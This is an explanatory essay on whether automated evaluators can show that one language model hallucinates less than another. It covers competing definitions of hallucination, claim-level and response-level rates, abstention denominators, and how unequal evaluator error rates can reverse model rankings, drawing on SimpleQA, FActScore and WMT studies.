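# Can automated evaluators alone show that one language model hallucinates less than another?

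## What is counted when one model is said to hallucinate less than another?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their text reads fluently even when it is wrong, and researchers call many of these errors hallucinations. Examples include a wrong date of birth or a line in a summary that has no basis in the document. Developers regularly announce that a new model hallucinates less than their last one, and public leaderboards rank models by how much they hallucinate.

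People rarely read all the outputs behind a claim that one model hallucinates less than another. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 each, and a comparison may need thousands of texts. So comparisons usually rely on an automated evaluator, a program (often itself a language model) that labels outputs as hallucinated or sound without a human. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five evaluators with human labels and urged users to check an evaluator's labels by hand before relying on it for new kinds of text or new systems. How much that advice matters depends on the kinds of errors evaluators make. But even an evaluator that made no errors would not fully settle which model hallucinates less, because "hallucinates less" can refer to several different counts.

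### Unsupported by a source, or false about the world

"Hallucination" has two common meanings, and the same sentence can count as a hallucination under one but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who worked on summarization then used it for any passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to mean a false claim about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it in this sense, for plausible but false statements.

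Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. This is a hallucination if judged against the passage, but correct if judged against the real world. They propose that every evaluation specify which reference settles what is true (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without these details, they question what a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures.

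Source-based counts also differ in whether they include claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary that correctly names the manufacturer, when the article never does, goes beyond the source without contradicting it. Godbole and Jia count both as errors because they require the document to support everything in the claim. Liu and colleagues propose a formal definition that counts only false claims and labels a claim "unknown" if nobody can settle it. Two careful teams using different definitions could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same summaries.

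Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination should be judged against the model's own training data instead. On their view, a model that repeats an error from its training data has made a factual mistake but has not hallucinated. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the leading models have seen it. Most published comparisons use one of the two more common definitions, in which a hallucination is either a claim that a supplied source does not support or a claim that is false about the world, but they do not always make clear which.

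### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

When there is a source document, the tool that needs the least computing power is usually an entailment classifier, a fairly small model that takes a document and a claim and returns a score for whether the document supports the claim. Godbole and Jia, who tested three MiniCheck classifiers, counted a claim as supported if it scored above 0.5. Some classifiers cannot process a long document whole, so the program running them splits it into chunks, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score.

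An LLM judge does the same job with a general-purpose model, which is given written instructions, the source and the claim, and returns a label. Godbole and Jia used GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo this way. The model needs no special training, but its labels depend partly on how the instructions are worded.

Long answers with no source text to check against require more steps. Min and colleagues break a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each against Wikipedia. A later method, SAFE, uses Google Search instead. SAFE is thorough but slow. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it took about 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response. OpenAI has used a similar method, in which its o3 model lists the factual claims in a response, then checks them on the web in batches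 of ten and marks each as true, false or unsure.

Short-answer graders have the easiest task. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. Their grader, a prompted ChatGPT model, compares the tested model's answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. They did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 of its verdicts and disagreed with two.

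Each of these evaluators can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a hallucination, or it can flag a sound statement. Suppose that careful human readers and an evaluator both label the same 1,000 claims, with these (invented) results:

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, by human labels | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound, by human labels | 45 | 855 | 900 |
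| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true hallucination rate, *h*, is the share of claims that careful human labellers would call hallucinated, here 100 in 1,000 or 10%. The flagged rate, *q*, is the share that the evaluator flags as hallucinated, here 12.5%. A leaderboard that relies on the evaluator alone shows *q*. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of hallucinated claims that the evaluator catches (80 of 100, or 80%), and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Because sound claims are so much more common than hallucinated ones, more than a third of the flags in this table (45 of 125) are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Godbole and Jia use "positive" to mean a supported claim, so their true positive rate is 1 − *f* and their true negative rate is *s*.

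### Claims or whole responses

Even with a perfect evaluator, for which *q* equals *h*, we still have to choose the unit to count. A claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that are hallucinated, while a response-level rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one hallucination.

The error rate per claim and the error rate per response can differ widely. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then about 18% of 20-claim responses contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A developer could accurately report either figure. The per-claim rate matters more to someone who takes single facts from a model's text, and the per-response rate matters more to someone who forwards the whole answer to a client.

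The assumption that errors are independent roughly holds within one answer. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies, and almost none between claims further apart. The assumption fails badly across answers, because some subjects are much harder than others. Min and colleagues found that the supported share of ChatGPT's facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. When errors are concentrated in the hard prompts, fewer responses contain one. If one prompt in ten has a 10% error rate and the other nine have none, the average is still 1%, but only about 9% of the 20-claim responses contain an error. The 18% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

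Models also differ in how many claims they make, which can reverse a comparison. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 0.8% error rate and 30 claims per answer makes at least one error in about 21% of its answers. That is worse than the 18% for the model with the higher error rate and shorter answers.

OpenAI has reported larger improvements per claim than per response for two successive models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it tested the new model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Single claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of the previous model, GPT-5.4, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. That is surely part of the reason, but some gap would appear even with equal numbers of claims, because on hard material the share of responses containing an error falls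 more slowly than the claim error rate. If each response makes 20 claims and each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 88% of responses contain an error. Cutting the claim error rate by 23%, to 7.7%, still leaves about 80% of responses with an error, a fall of only 9%. *Introducing GPT-5.4* had earlier given a 33% reduction in errors for claims and 18% for full responses, again on prompts that users had flagged.

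Which model ranks better can even depend on whether wrong claims or responses with errors are counted. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found slightly fewer wrong claims from o3 than from GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but more responses with a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). Both gaps are small, and only the claim-level count includes minor errors, so this is weak evidence about the two models.

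Claim-level scores also depend on how they are averaged. Min and colleagues compute the share of supported claims in each response and then average over responses, so a biography with two facts weighs as much as one with forty. If one answer has 2 claims, both supported, and another has 38 claims, 10 of them unsupported, averaging by response gives 87% supported, while pooling all the claims gives 75%.

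Subtracting a factuality score from 100% also doesn't always give a hallucination rate, because the remainder can include other faults. The search-based system PerplexityAI got a FActScore of 71.5%, which leaves 28.5%. By the human labels in the same study, only about 12% of its facts lacked support in Wikipedia. The other 16% or so were irrelevant to the person in question, often because the system had copied search results wholesale. Irrelevance is a fault, but few people would call it hallucination in either sense.

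### Wrong answers out of how many?

Each answer to a short question is either right or wrong, but the denominator is harder to choose because a model may also decline to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results, without web access, for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model, and its predecessor, o4-mini. The newer model got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI confirmed the abstention rates a month later.

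These numbers yield at least three fair error rates. The first, wrong answers per question (26% against 75%), measures how often such questions will bring back something false. The second, wrong answers per attempted answer, shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives (26 of 48, or 54%, against 75 of 99, or 76%). The third, wrong answers per question not answered correctly, measures how often a model that lacks the right answer makes one up instead of declining to answer (26 of 78, or 33%, against 75 of 76, or 99%). Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, uses the third denominator for the "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test.

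The newer model has a lower error rate on all three measures, so this objection doesn't undermine the claim that it hallucinates less than o4-mini on SimpleQA. But the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Errors fell by about two thirds per question, or per question not answered correctly, but by less than 30% per attempted answer. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, the figure that most scoreboards rank by.

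Other pairs change order when the denominator changes. The table adds two more models from the same system card and an invented pair, X and Y.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
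| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| X (invented) | 60% | 34% | 6% | 34% | 36% | 85% |
| Y (invented) | 30% | 36% | 34% | 36% | 55% | 51% |

Of every 100 questions, X answers 60 correctly and 34 wrongly, and declines to answer 6. Y answers 30 correctly and 36 wrongly, and declines 34. X therefore hallucinates slightly less than Y as a share of all questions (34% against 36%), but much more as a share of the questions not answered correctly (85% against 51%). Both counts are valid. The first measures how often users get a wrong answer, and the second measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't give the correct answer.

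The two OpenAI models show that the problem also arises with real data. The tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano gives fewer wrong answers per question than the much stronger gpt-5-thinking, mostly because it abstains on more than half the test. When it does answer, it is wrong about three times in four. Which model hallucinates less therefore depends on whether errors are counted per question or per answer given. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that makes this trade-off explicit: one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong one. On the figures above, gpt-5-thinking scores higher if *p* is below about 4.9. If a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good, the nano model is the better choice, but both scores are then well below zero, so abstaining on every question would be better still.

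Other laboratories have reported similar pairs. On *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 was wrong on 16% of all questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 44%. Among attempted answers, however, Claude's error rate was slightly higher, at 46% against Gemini's 44%. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was wrong in 48% of the answers it gave and GPT-4o in 45%. But the Llama model refused 83% of the questions, so it was wrong on about 8% of all questions, compared with about 43% for GPT-4o.

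More recently, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. The newer model therefore hallucinates more per question. It also hallucinates more per question not answered correctly, because its errors increased while the number of questions without a correct answer fell. Its hallucination rate per attempted answer could be higher or lower, depending on whether incorrect or correct answers increased by a larger proportion.

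Papers disagree on what counts as an abstention, although the discussion so far has assumed a single definition. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which a Carrie Underwood album went gold, and the reference answer is October 23, 2018. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer "October 2018" is "not attempted", because it leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it. Under the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, the same answer is "incorrect", because it is incomplete.

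Haas and colleagues also changed the grading rules. Under their rules, an answer that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. They also replaced an instruction to match numbers to the last significant figure with an explicit range of accepted values for each question. For example, one model put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333, while the reference answer is 8,282. The old grader marked this incorrect, but the new one accepted it. Such changes affect the scores of models that often hedge or round more than those of other models, so scores from two versions of a grader should not be compared.

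### Answer length and web access

Two further conditions belong in any claim of this sort, because each can move a model's rate while the model itself stays the same.

The first is answer length. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, varying only the requested length. The claim-level error rate rose steadily, from 5.5% at about 100 words to 9.5% at about 500. Their evaluator agreed with human annotators on only 89% of facts, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. They found a milder trend in descriptions of things other than people, and attribute the pattern mainly to the model running out of high-confidence facts. A developer could therefore cut the measured rate by about two fifths by having a model write shorter biographies, without adding to its knowledge. The effect is stronger at response level, because a longer answer contains more claims and each is more likely to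 be wrong.

The other is web access. A model that can search may need to remember little, and Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, so they reserve the test for models without them. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), with questions that Wikipedia can answer, likewise aims to measure what a model recalls without a search tool. Such results are weak evidence of how a chatbot that looks things up by default will perform, and a low error rate with search on may not hold for the same model without it. OpenAI's release tests of GPT-5.3 Instant on higher-stakes subjects such as medicine and law found that hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without. VentureBeat's headline, *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus*, gave only the larger number.

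## How can an evaluator's mistakes change which model looks better?

Two teams could agree on what to count, answer length and web access, and still rank the same two models in opposite orders because their evaluators make different mistakes. Simple algebra shows when this can happen.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

An evaluator's flags fall on two kinds of claim. A share *h* of the claims are hallucinated and the evaluator catches a share *s* of those, which adds *h* × *s* to the flagged rate. The remaining share, 1 − *h*, are sound, and the evaluator wrongly flags a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *h*) × *f*. The flagged rate is the sum:

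q = h·s + (1 − h)·f

The hypothetical evaluator from the previous section (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05) would measure a true hallucination rate of 10% as 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%.

Collecting the terms that contain *h* gives a more useful form:

q = f + (s − f)·h = f + J·h

Here *J* is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals *s* − *f*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags sound and hallucinated claims equally often. A model that never hallucinates still has a flagged rate of *f*, and each percentage-point increase in the true hallucination rate raises the flagged rate by only *J* points.

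So the flagged rate is too high for models that rarely hallucinate and too low for models that often do. The evaluator above gives a flagged rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%, and 35% when the true rate is 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when the true rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), in the notation used here, which is 20% for this evaluator.

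### When the evaluator treats both models alike

Suppose that *s* and *f* are the same on the outputs of models A and B. Subtracting one flagged rate from the other removes the constant *f*:

q_A − q_B = J·(h_A − h_B)

As long as *J* is above 0, the model that hallucinates less also has the lower expected flagged rate. Even a poor evaluator can therefore rank the models correctly, given enough test items. But the expected gap in flagged rates is only *J* times the true gap. If A hallucinates on 6% of claims and B on 9%, the evaluator above (*J* = 0.75) flags an expected 9.5% and 11.75%, so a gap of 3 points becomes 2.25.

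Relative improvements shrink more. A's true rate is 33% lower than B's, but its flagged rate is only 19% lower, because false alarms raise both flagged rates. Misses alone wouldn't do this, because without false alarms *q* is *s* × *h* and the ratio between the models stays correct. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies the same algebra to a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire to decide who had recovered normal function. The questionnaire classified 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group as recovered, a ratio of about 3.5. Given its known error rates, the true shares were probably nearer 43% and 2%, a ratio of about 19, because most of the apparent recoveries on placebo were false alarms.

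The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If claims are independent, detecting the difference between the 6% and 9% models with this evaluator takes about 2.4 times as many claims as with perfect labels.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that, because of this shrinkage, people should choose evaluators by *J* rather than accuracy. In one of their cases, two LLM judges checked 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which violated a policy. Judge B was more accurate (90% against 85%) because it wrongly flagged 69 harmless responses, while Judge A wrongly flagged 133. Judge A had the higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49), so it preserves more of any true difference between models. This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but *J* isn't enough by itself either. If the two models' true rates were 1% and 2%, Judge B would need slightly fewer responses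 to detect the difference, because its flags contain less noise.

All of this assumes that the evaluator has the same error rates for every model. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and warn that a judge that favours its own model family would violate it.

### When the error rates differ

Now let each model have its own *s* and *f*. The difference between the flagged rates becomes:

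q_A − q_B = J_A·h_A − J_B·h_B + (f_A − f_B)

The last term has nothing to do with how often either model hallucinates. Take the same two models, with true rates of 6% and 9%, and an evaluator that catches 80% of hallucinations from both. Suppose, though, that it wrongly flags 8% of A's sound claims and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A paraphrases more freely. For 1,000 claims from each model, the expected counts are:

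| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 60 | 90 |
| Hallucinated and flagged | 48 | 72 |
| Sound claims | 940 | 910 |
| Sound but flagged | 75 | 18 |
| All flagged claims | 123 | 90 |
| Flagged rate | 12.3% | 9.0% |

The worse model appears better by 3.3 points. The first two terms of the formula give 4.3% − 7.0%, or −2.7 points, which is the right direction, but the difference in false alarms adds 6 points the other way. The evaluator's overall accuracy, about 94% on the 2,000 claims, would not raise suspicion.

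B's flagged rate is also almost exactly right, but by luck, because its 18 false alarms offset its 18 missed hallucinations. An evaluator's net error on a model is the flagged rate minus the true rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a measured difference between two models is one net error minus the other. The order therefore flips when the evaluator's net error on the better model exceeds its net error on the worse one by more than the true gap. Here the net error is 6.3 points on the better model and almost zero on B, and the true gap is 3 points, so the order flips.

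Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, and it can bias a comparison in either direction. If the two false-alarm rates were swapped, so that the evaluator flagged 2% of A's sound claims and 8% of B's, it would flag 6.7% of all A's claims and 14.5% of all B's. A is better, but a developer would announce a 54% reduction in hallucinations when the true reduction is 33%.

An evaluator's sensitivity can also differ between models. An LLM judge that makes the same factual error as the model it is judging will pass the false claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this effect on multiple-choice questions, using one model's answers as the key to mark the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases by a large amount for models from its own provider.

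### Why false alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare

In the worked example, A's false-alarm rate was 8%, but any rate above about 4.5%, which is 2.5 points more than B's, would have reversed the order. If the false-alarm rate were 2% for both models, a change in sensitivity alone could reverse the order, but the evaluator's sensitivity on B's hallucinations would have to fall from 80% to below 54%.

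This imbalance arises because false alarms can happen on any sound claim, so *f* has a weight of 1 − *h* in the formula, while misses can happen only on hallucinated claims, so *s* has a weight of *h*. At a true rate of 6%, a one-point change in the false alarm rate moves the flagged rate about 16 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity, and at 1%, 99 times as far. So as models hallucinate less, a comparison between them depends more on how often the evaluator flags sound claims and less on how well it catches hallucinations.

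Medical screening tests have the same problem. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a study of tuberculosis testing, gives figures for a condition that affects 20% of people. Raising a test's sensitivity by 10 points finds 20 more true cases per thousand people, but lowering its specificity (1 − *f*) by 10 points adds 80 false positives. When 80% of people have the condition, the same changes find 80 more true cases and add 20 false positives.

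When faults are rare, even an evaluator with a low false-alarm rate can give more false warnings than real ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which concerns medical errors and not hallucination, estimates that 63% of its strongest judge's warnings would be real if 5% of actions were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%, yet even that rate would make it hard to compare two systems with fault rates of 1% and 2%.

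### What a larger test can and cannot fix

Running an evaluator on more outputs reduces random error, which comes from the chance selection of prompts and claims in the test. It does not reduce the difference between the models' false alarm rates. That difference is a systematic error, which the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

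In the worked example, a bigger test is more likely to favor the wrong model. With 100 claims per model, A, the better model, comes out ahead by chance about one time in five. With 1,000, that happens less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval around the false 3.3-point gap also narrows, from roughly ±2.7 points with 1,000 claims per model to ±0.3 with 100,000, so the published result looks very precise even though it is wrong.

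Lee and colleagues simulated how a judge's errors affect a single model's score. Their judge passed 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. They simulated 10,000 tests of 1,000 items at each of 21 true accuracy levels. The usual 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimate how much of evaluators' error is of this lasting kind, though for older metrics and general quality ratings. Across 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, disagreed with human raters about which system was better in 14.1% of pairs. They estimate that BLEU would still pick the wrong system in 12.7% of pairs with unlimited test data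 and noise-free human labels. For summarization, the corresponding figures for ROUGE, a similar metric, were 29.6% and 29.4%, so almost none of the error came from small test sets.

The same study also contains the best argument for automated evaluation. Human ratings don't have this bias when humans define the standard, but a small set of them is very noisy. Wei and Jia found that some translation metrics picked the better system more reliably than a few human judgments did, especially when the two systems were close. A slightly biased evaluator can therefore be more reliable than a small human study. This depends on how large the evaluator's bias is relative to the true gap between the systems, and running the evaluator on more outputs doesn't show how they compare.

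### How unequal would the evaluator have to be?

Readers of a published comparison usually see two flagged rates and nothing else. They can still ask how differently the evaluator would have to treat the two models to produce the whole gap by itself. Suppose both models have the same true rate *h*. The general formula then reduces to:

q_A − q_B = h·(s_A − s_B) + (1 − h)·(f_A − f_B)

If only the false-alarm rates differ, they must differ by the gap divided by 1 − *h*. If only the sensitivities differ, they must differ by the gap divided by *h*. For a published gap of 3 points, this gives:

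| True rate of both models | Difference in *f* that explains the gap | Difference in *s* that explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 points | impossible |
| 5% | 3.2 points | 60 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 30 points |
| 20% | 3.8 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 6.0 points | 6 points |

Smaller differences can also combine. At a true rate of 10%, 2 points of *f* and 12 points of *s* are together enough.

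Outsiders don't know the true hallucination rate, but the middle column barely changes while that rate is low. So when hallucinations are rare, a difference in false-alarm rates slightly larger than the published gap can explain the whole gap.

Some gaps between models are small enough for evaluator error to explain. OpenAI's claim-level figures for o3 and GPT-4o differ by only 0.2 points, and a difference of less than a quarter of a point in the evaluator's false-alarm rate between the two models would account for that. Evaluator error is a much less plausible explanation for the gap on SimpleQA between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, whose wrong-answer rates differ by 49 points. For the two models to be equally bad, the grader's false-alarm rate or its sensitivity would have to differ between them by at least that much, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues disagreed with almost none of the grader's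 judgments that they spot-checked.

Most published gaps fall between these cases, and for them the calculation can only show what to check, which is how much *f* and *s* vary from model to model. It can never rule out equal true rates on its own, since in principle every flag could be a false alarm. Measuring the variation takes human labels on both models' outputs. A pooled score for the evaluator is not enough. Crayton found false-alarm rates between 2.6% and 33.3% across six ways of prompting the same models, even though the scorer's overall F1 (a common accuracy measure) was high, at 0.916. The samples were small enough for chance to explain the spread.

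### Unequal treatment in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have measured this kind of unequal treatment on a larger scale, because an annual competition, WMT, provides expert ratings for many systems. Their results concern translation quality, not hallucination, and most of the metrics give graded scores instead of flags.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, start from the idea that a metric should treat all systems the same. They pool the systems and estimate the human rating that corresponds to each metric score. They then use this conversion to predict each system's average human rating, and subtract the average that humans actually gave. A positive result means that the metric overrates the system. Their measure, SysDep, is the largest of these differences minus the smallest, which is the most the metric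 can distort a comparison between any two of the systems.

In Chinese-to-English translation at WMT23, XCOMET was the metric that agreed best with human ratings of individual passages, but its errors differed between systems. Average human ratings of the 15 systems ranged from −2.1 for the best to −6.6 for the worst, where 0 means no errors. XCOMET underrated the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, by 0.82 and overrated the worst, NLLB-Greedy, by about 2.0. SysDep, the gap between these two errors, was therefore 2.8, well over half of the 4.5-point range in human ratings. As a result, NLLB-Greedy rose from 15th place to 12th, and Lan-BridgeMT lost first place to a GPT-4 system. The same XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for one of these two systems and −10.2 for the other.

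To test whether this could be chance, von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split each system's ratings randomly in half and treated the halves as separate systems. The largest SysDep this produced for XCOMET was about 0.7. For Chinese and Hebrew into English, every metric's real SysDep was higher than any value from random splitting, but this did not always hold for English into German. The lowest real value for Chinese into English was 1.6, from GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a large language model to find the errors. The metric prismSrc did worse than a dummy metric that scores systems by their names.

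SysDep overstates the problem somewhat, because it would be above zero even for an evaluator that has the same error rates on every system. If *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 for every model, about half of the evaluator's flags are correct on a model with a 6% true rate, and about 61% on a model with a 9% rate. Using a single conversion from flags to human labels will therefore overstate the better model's hallucination rate and understate the worse model's. This is the same harmless shrinkage by *J*, and it fits well with XCOMET underrating the top systems and overrating the bottom ones. However, uniform shrinkage can't change any system's rank, so NLLB-Greedy's rise in the ranking needs a further explanation.

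The other measure applies when an evaluator compares two outputs side by side and prefers one or declares a tie. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, look only at the cases where the evaluator and the human disagree. A mistake scores 2 if it reverses a human preference and 1 if it confuses a preference with a tie, with a plus sign if it helps the first system and a minus sign if it helps the second. The Favi-Score is the average over all the mistakes, so it runs from −2 to 2.

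A score of zero means that the mistakes cancel out, so the system that human judges prefer still wins, however many mistakes there are. But an evaluator that errs on only 10% of comparisons can pick the wrong winner if its errors all favour the same system.

The main example uses nine English-to-German translators from WMT22, eight machine systems and one human. Human raters put the human translator, ref-B, and a system called Online-W at the top. COMET-22, a well-established metric, ranked ref-B much lower and another system, QUARTZ, much higher. The two rankings agreed on 61.1% of the pairwise results. Even where they agreed on the winner, the metric's margin could be badly off. Humans preferred Online-W to JDExploreAcademy by 5.5 percentage points, with many ties, but COMET-22 gave a margin of 15.3 points.

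The Favi-Score is an average per mistake, so it needs to be read together with the number of mistakes. In a test of a thousand comparisons, three mistakes that all favour one system can produce the maximum score of 2 but change the result almost not at all. Across all the tasks that von Däniken and colleagues studied, the evaluator was more likely to pick the wrong winner for pairs of systems with higher scores, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.25.

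## What happened when evaluators were checked against human labels?

Hallucination research has no equivalent of WMT's yearly expert ratings. One of the closest substitutes is a study by Godbole and Jia, who ran five evaluators on claims that people had already labelled. For each system that wrote the claims, they compared the share flagged by each evaluator with the share flagged by people.

### The claims, the evaluators and the systems

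The claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools 11 datasets. Each item has a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The datasets include news summaries, summaries of conversations, long answers to questions and sentences from Wikipedia. One of them, RAGTruth, mixes four kinds of input, so Godbole and Jia split it, which gave them 14 sets. More than one system wrote the claims in 12 of the 14 sets, and six systems wrote them in eight of those 12.

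The five evaluators were gpt-4-turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck classifiers: Bespoke-7B, MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa. When they were released, gpt-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B were the two best evaluators on the benchmark's leaderboard, which ranks by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, which equals (1 + *J*) / 2, so a balanced accuracy of 77% means a *J* of 0.54.

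All of these systems are old. The strongest are the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The others include small open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, as well as BART and T5, which are older than ChatGPT and produced some of the news summaries. We can therefore learn little about current models from the exact rates. The study matters because it has human labels for each system. Those labels are needed to test whether an evaluator treats systems unequally, and most evaluator benchmarks don't report them.

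### Evaluators with equal scores flag different claims

On average, gpt-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both evaluators flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 sets and below 65% on 9. If two evaluators flag 100 claims each, an overlap of 50% means that they have about 67 in common. The overlap was lower where hallucinations were rare.

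Evaluators with the same balanced accuracy can also make very different mixtures of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, gpt-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B both scored about 60%. But gpt-4-turbo caught 53% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the sound ones, while Bespoke-7B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. If few claims were actually hallucinated, Bespoke-7B's estimate of the hallucination rate would be about 15 percentage points higher than gpt-4-turbo's.

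A single evaluator's error rates also vary a lot with the kind of text, so rates measured on one kind are a poor guide to its errors on another. The sensitivity of gpt-4-turbo was 29% on one set of news summaries and 86% on a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 32%.

### The same summaries, rated at 11% or 32%

TofuEval-MediaSum contains summaries of conversations by six systems. By the human labels the systems were almost equally good, with between 18.6% and 20.4% of their claims hallucinated. The evaluators' average flagged rates, by contrast, ranged from 11% to 32%:

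| Evaluator | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | *J* | Average flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo | 41% | 4% | 0.37 | 11% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 42% | 10% | 0.33 | 16% |
| Bespoke-7B | 53% | 8% | 0.44 | 17% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 55% | 18% | 0.37 | 25% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 63% | 25% | 0.38 | 32% |
| Human labels | | | | 20% |

gpt-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same *J*, and so almost the same balanced accuracy. But gpt-4-turbo misses more than half of the hallucinations and raises few false alarms, so its flagged rate is about half the true rate. MiniCheck-RoBERTa wrongly flags a quarter of all sound claims, so its flagged rate is far above the true rate.

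The formula *q* = *f* + *J* × *h* gives the same averages, to the nearest percent, as expected, because over all the claims together it is just another way of counting the flags. Testing the formula means checking whether one pair of error rates also fits each system separately. For gpt-4-turbo, the formula predicts flagged rates of about 11% for all six systems. Five had rates between 11.2% and 12.7%, within two points of the prediction, but the sixth, which the dataset calls Model-Extra, had a rate of 6.3%.

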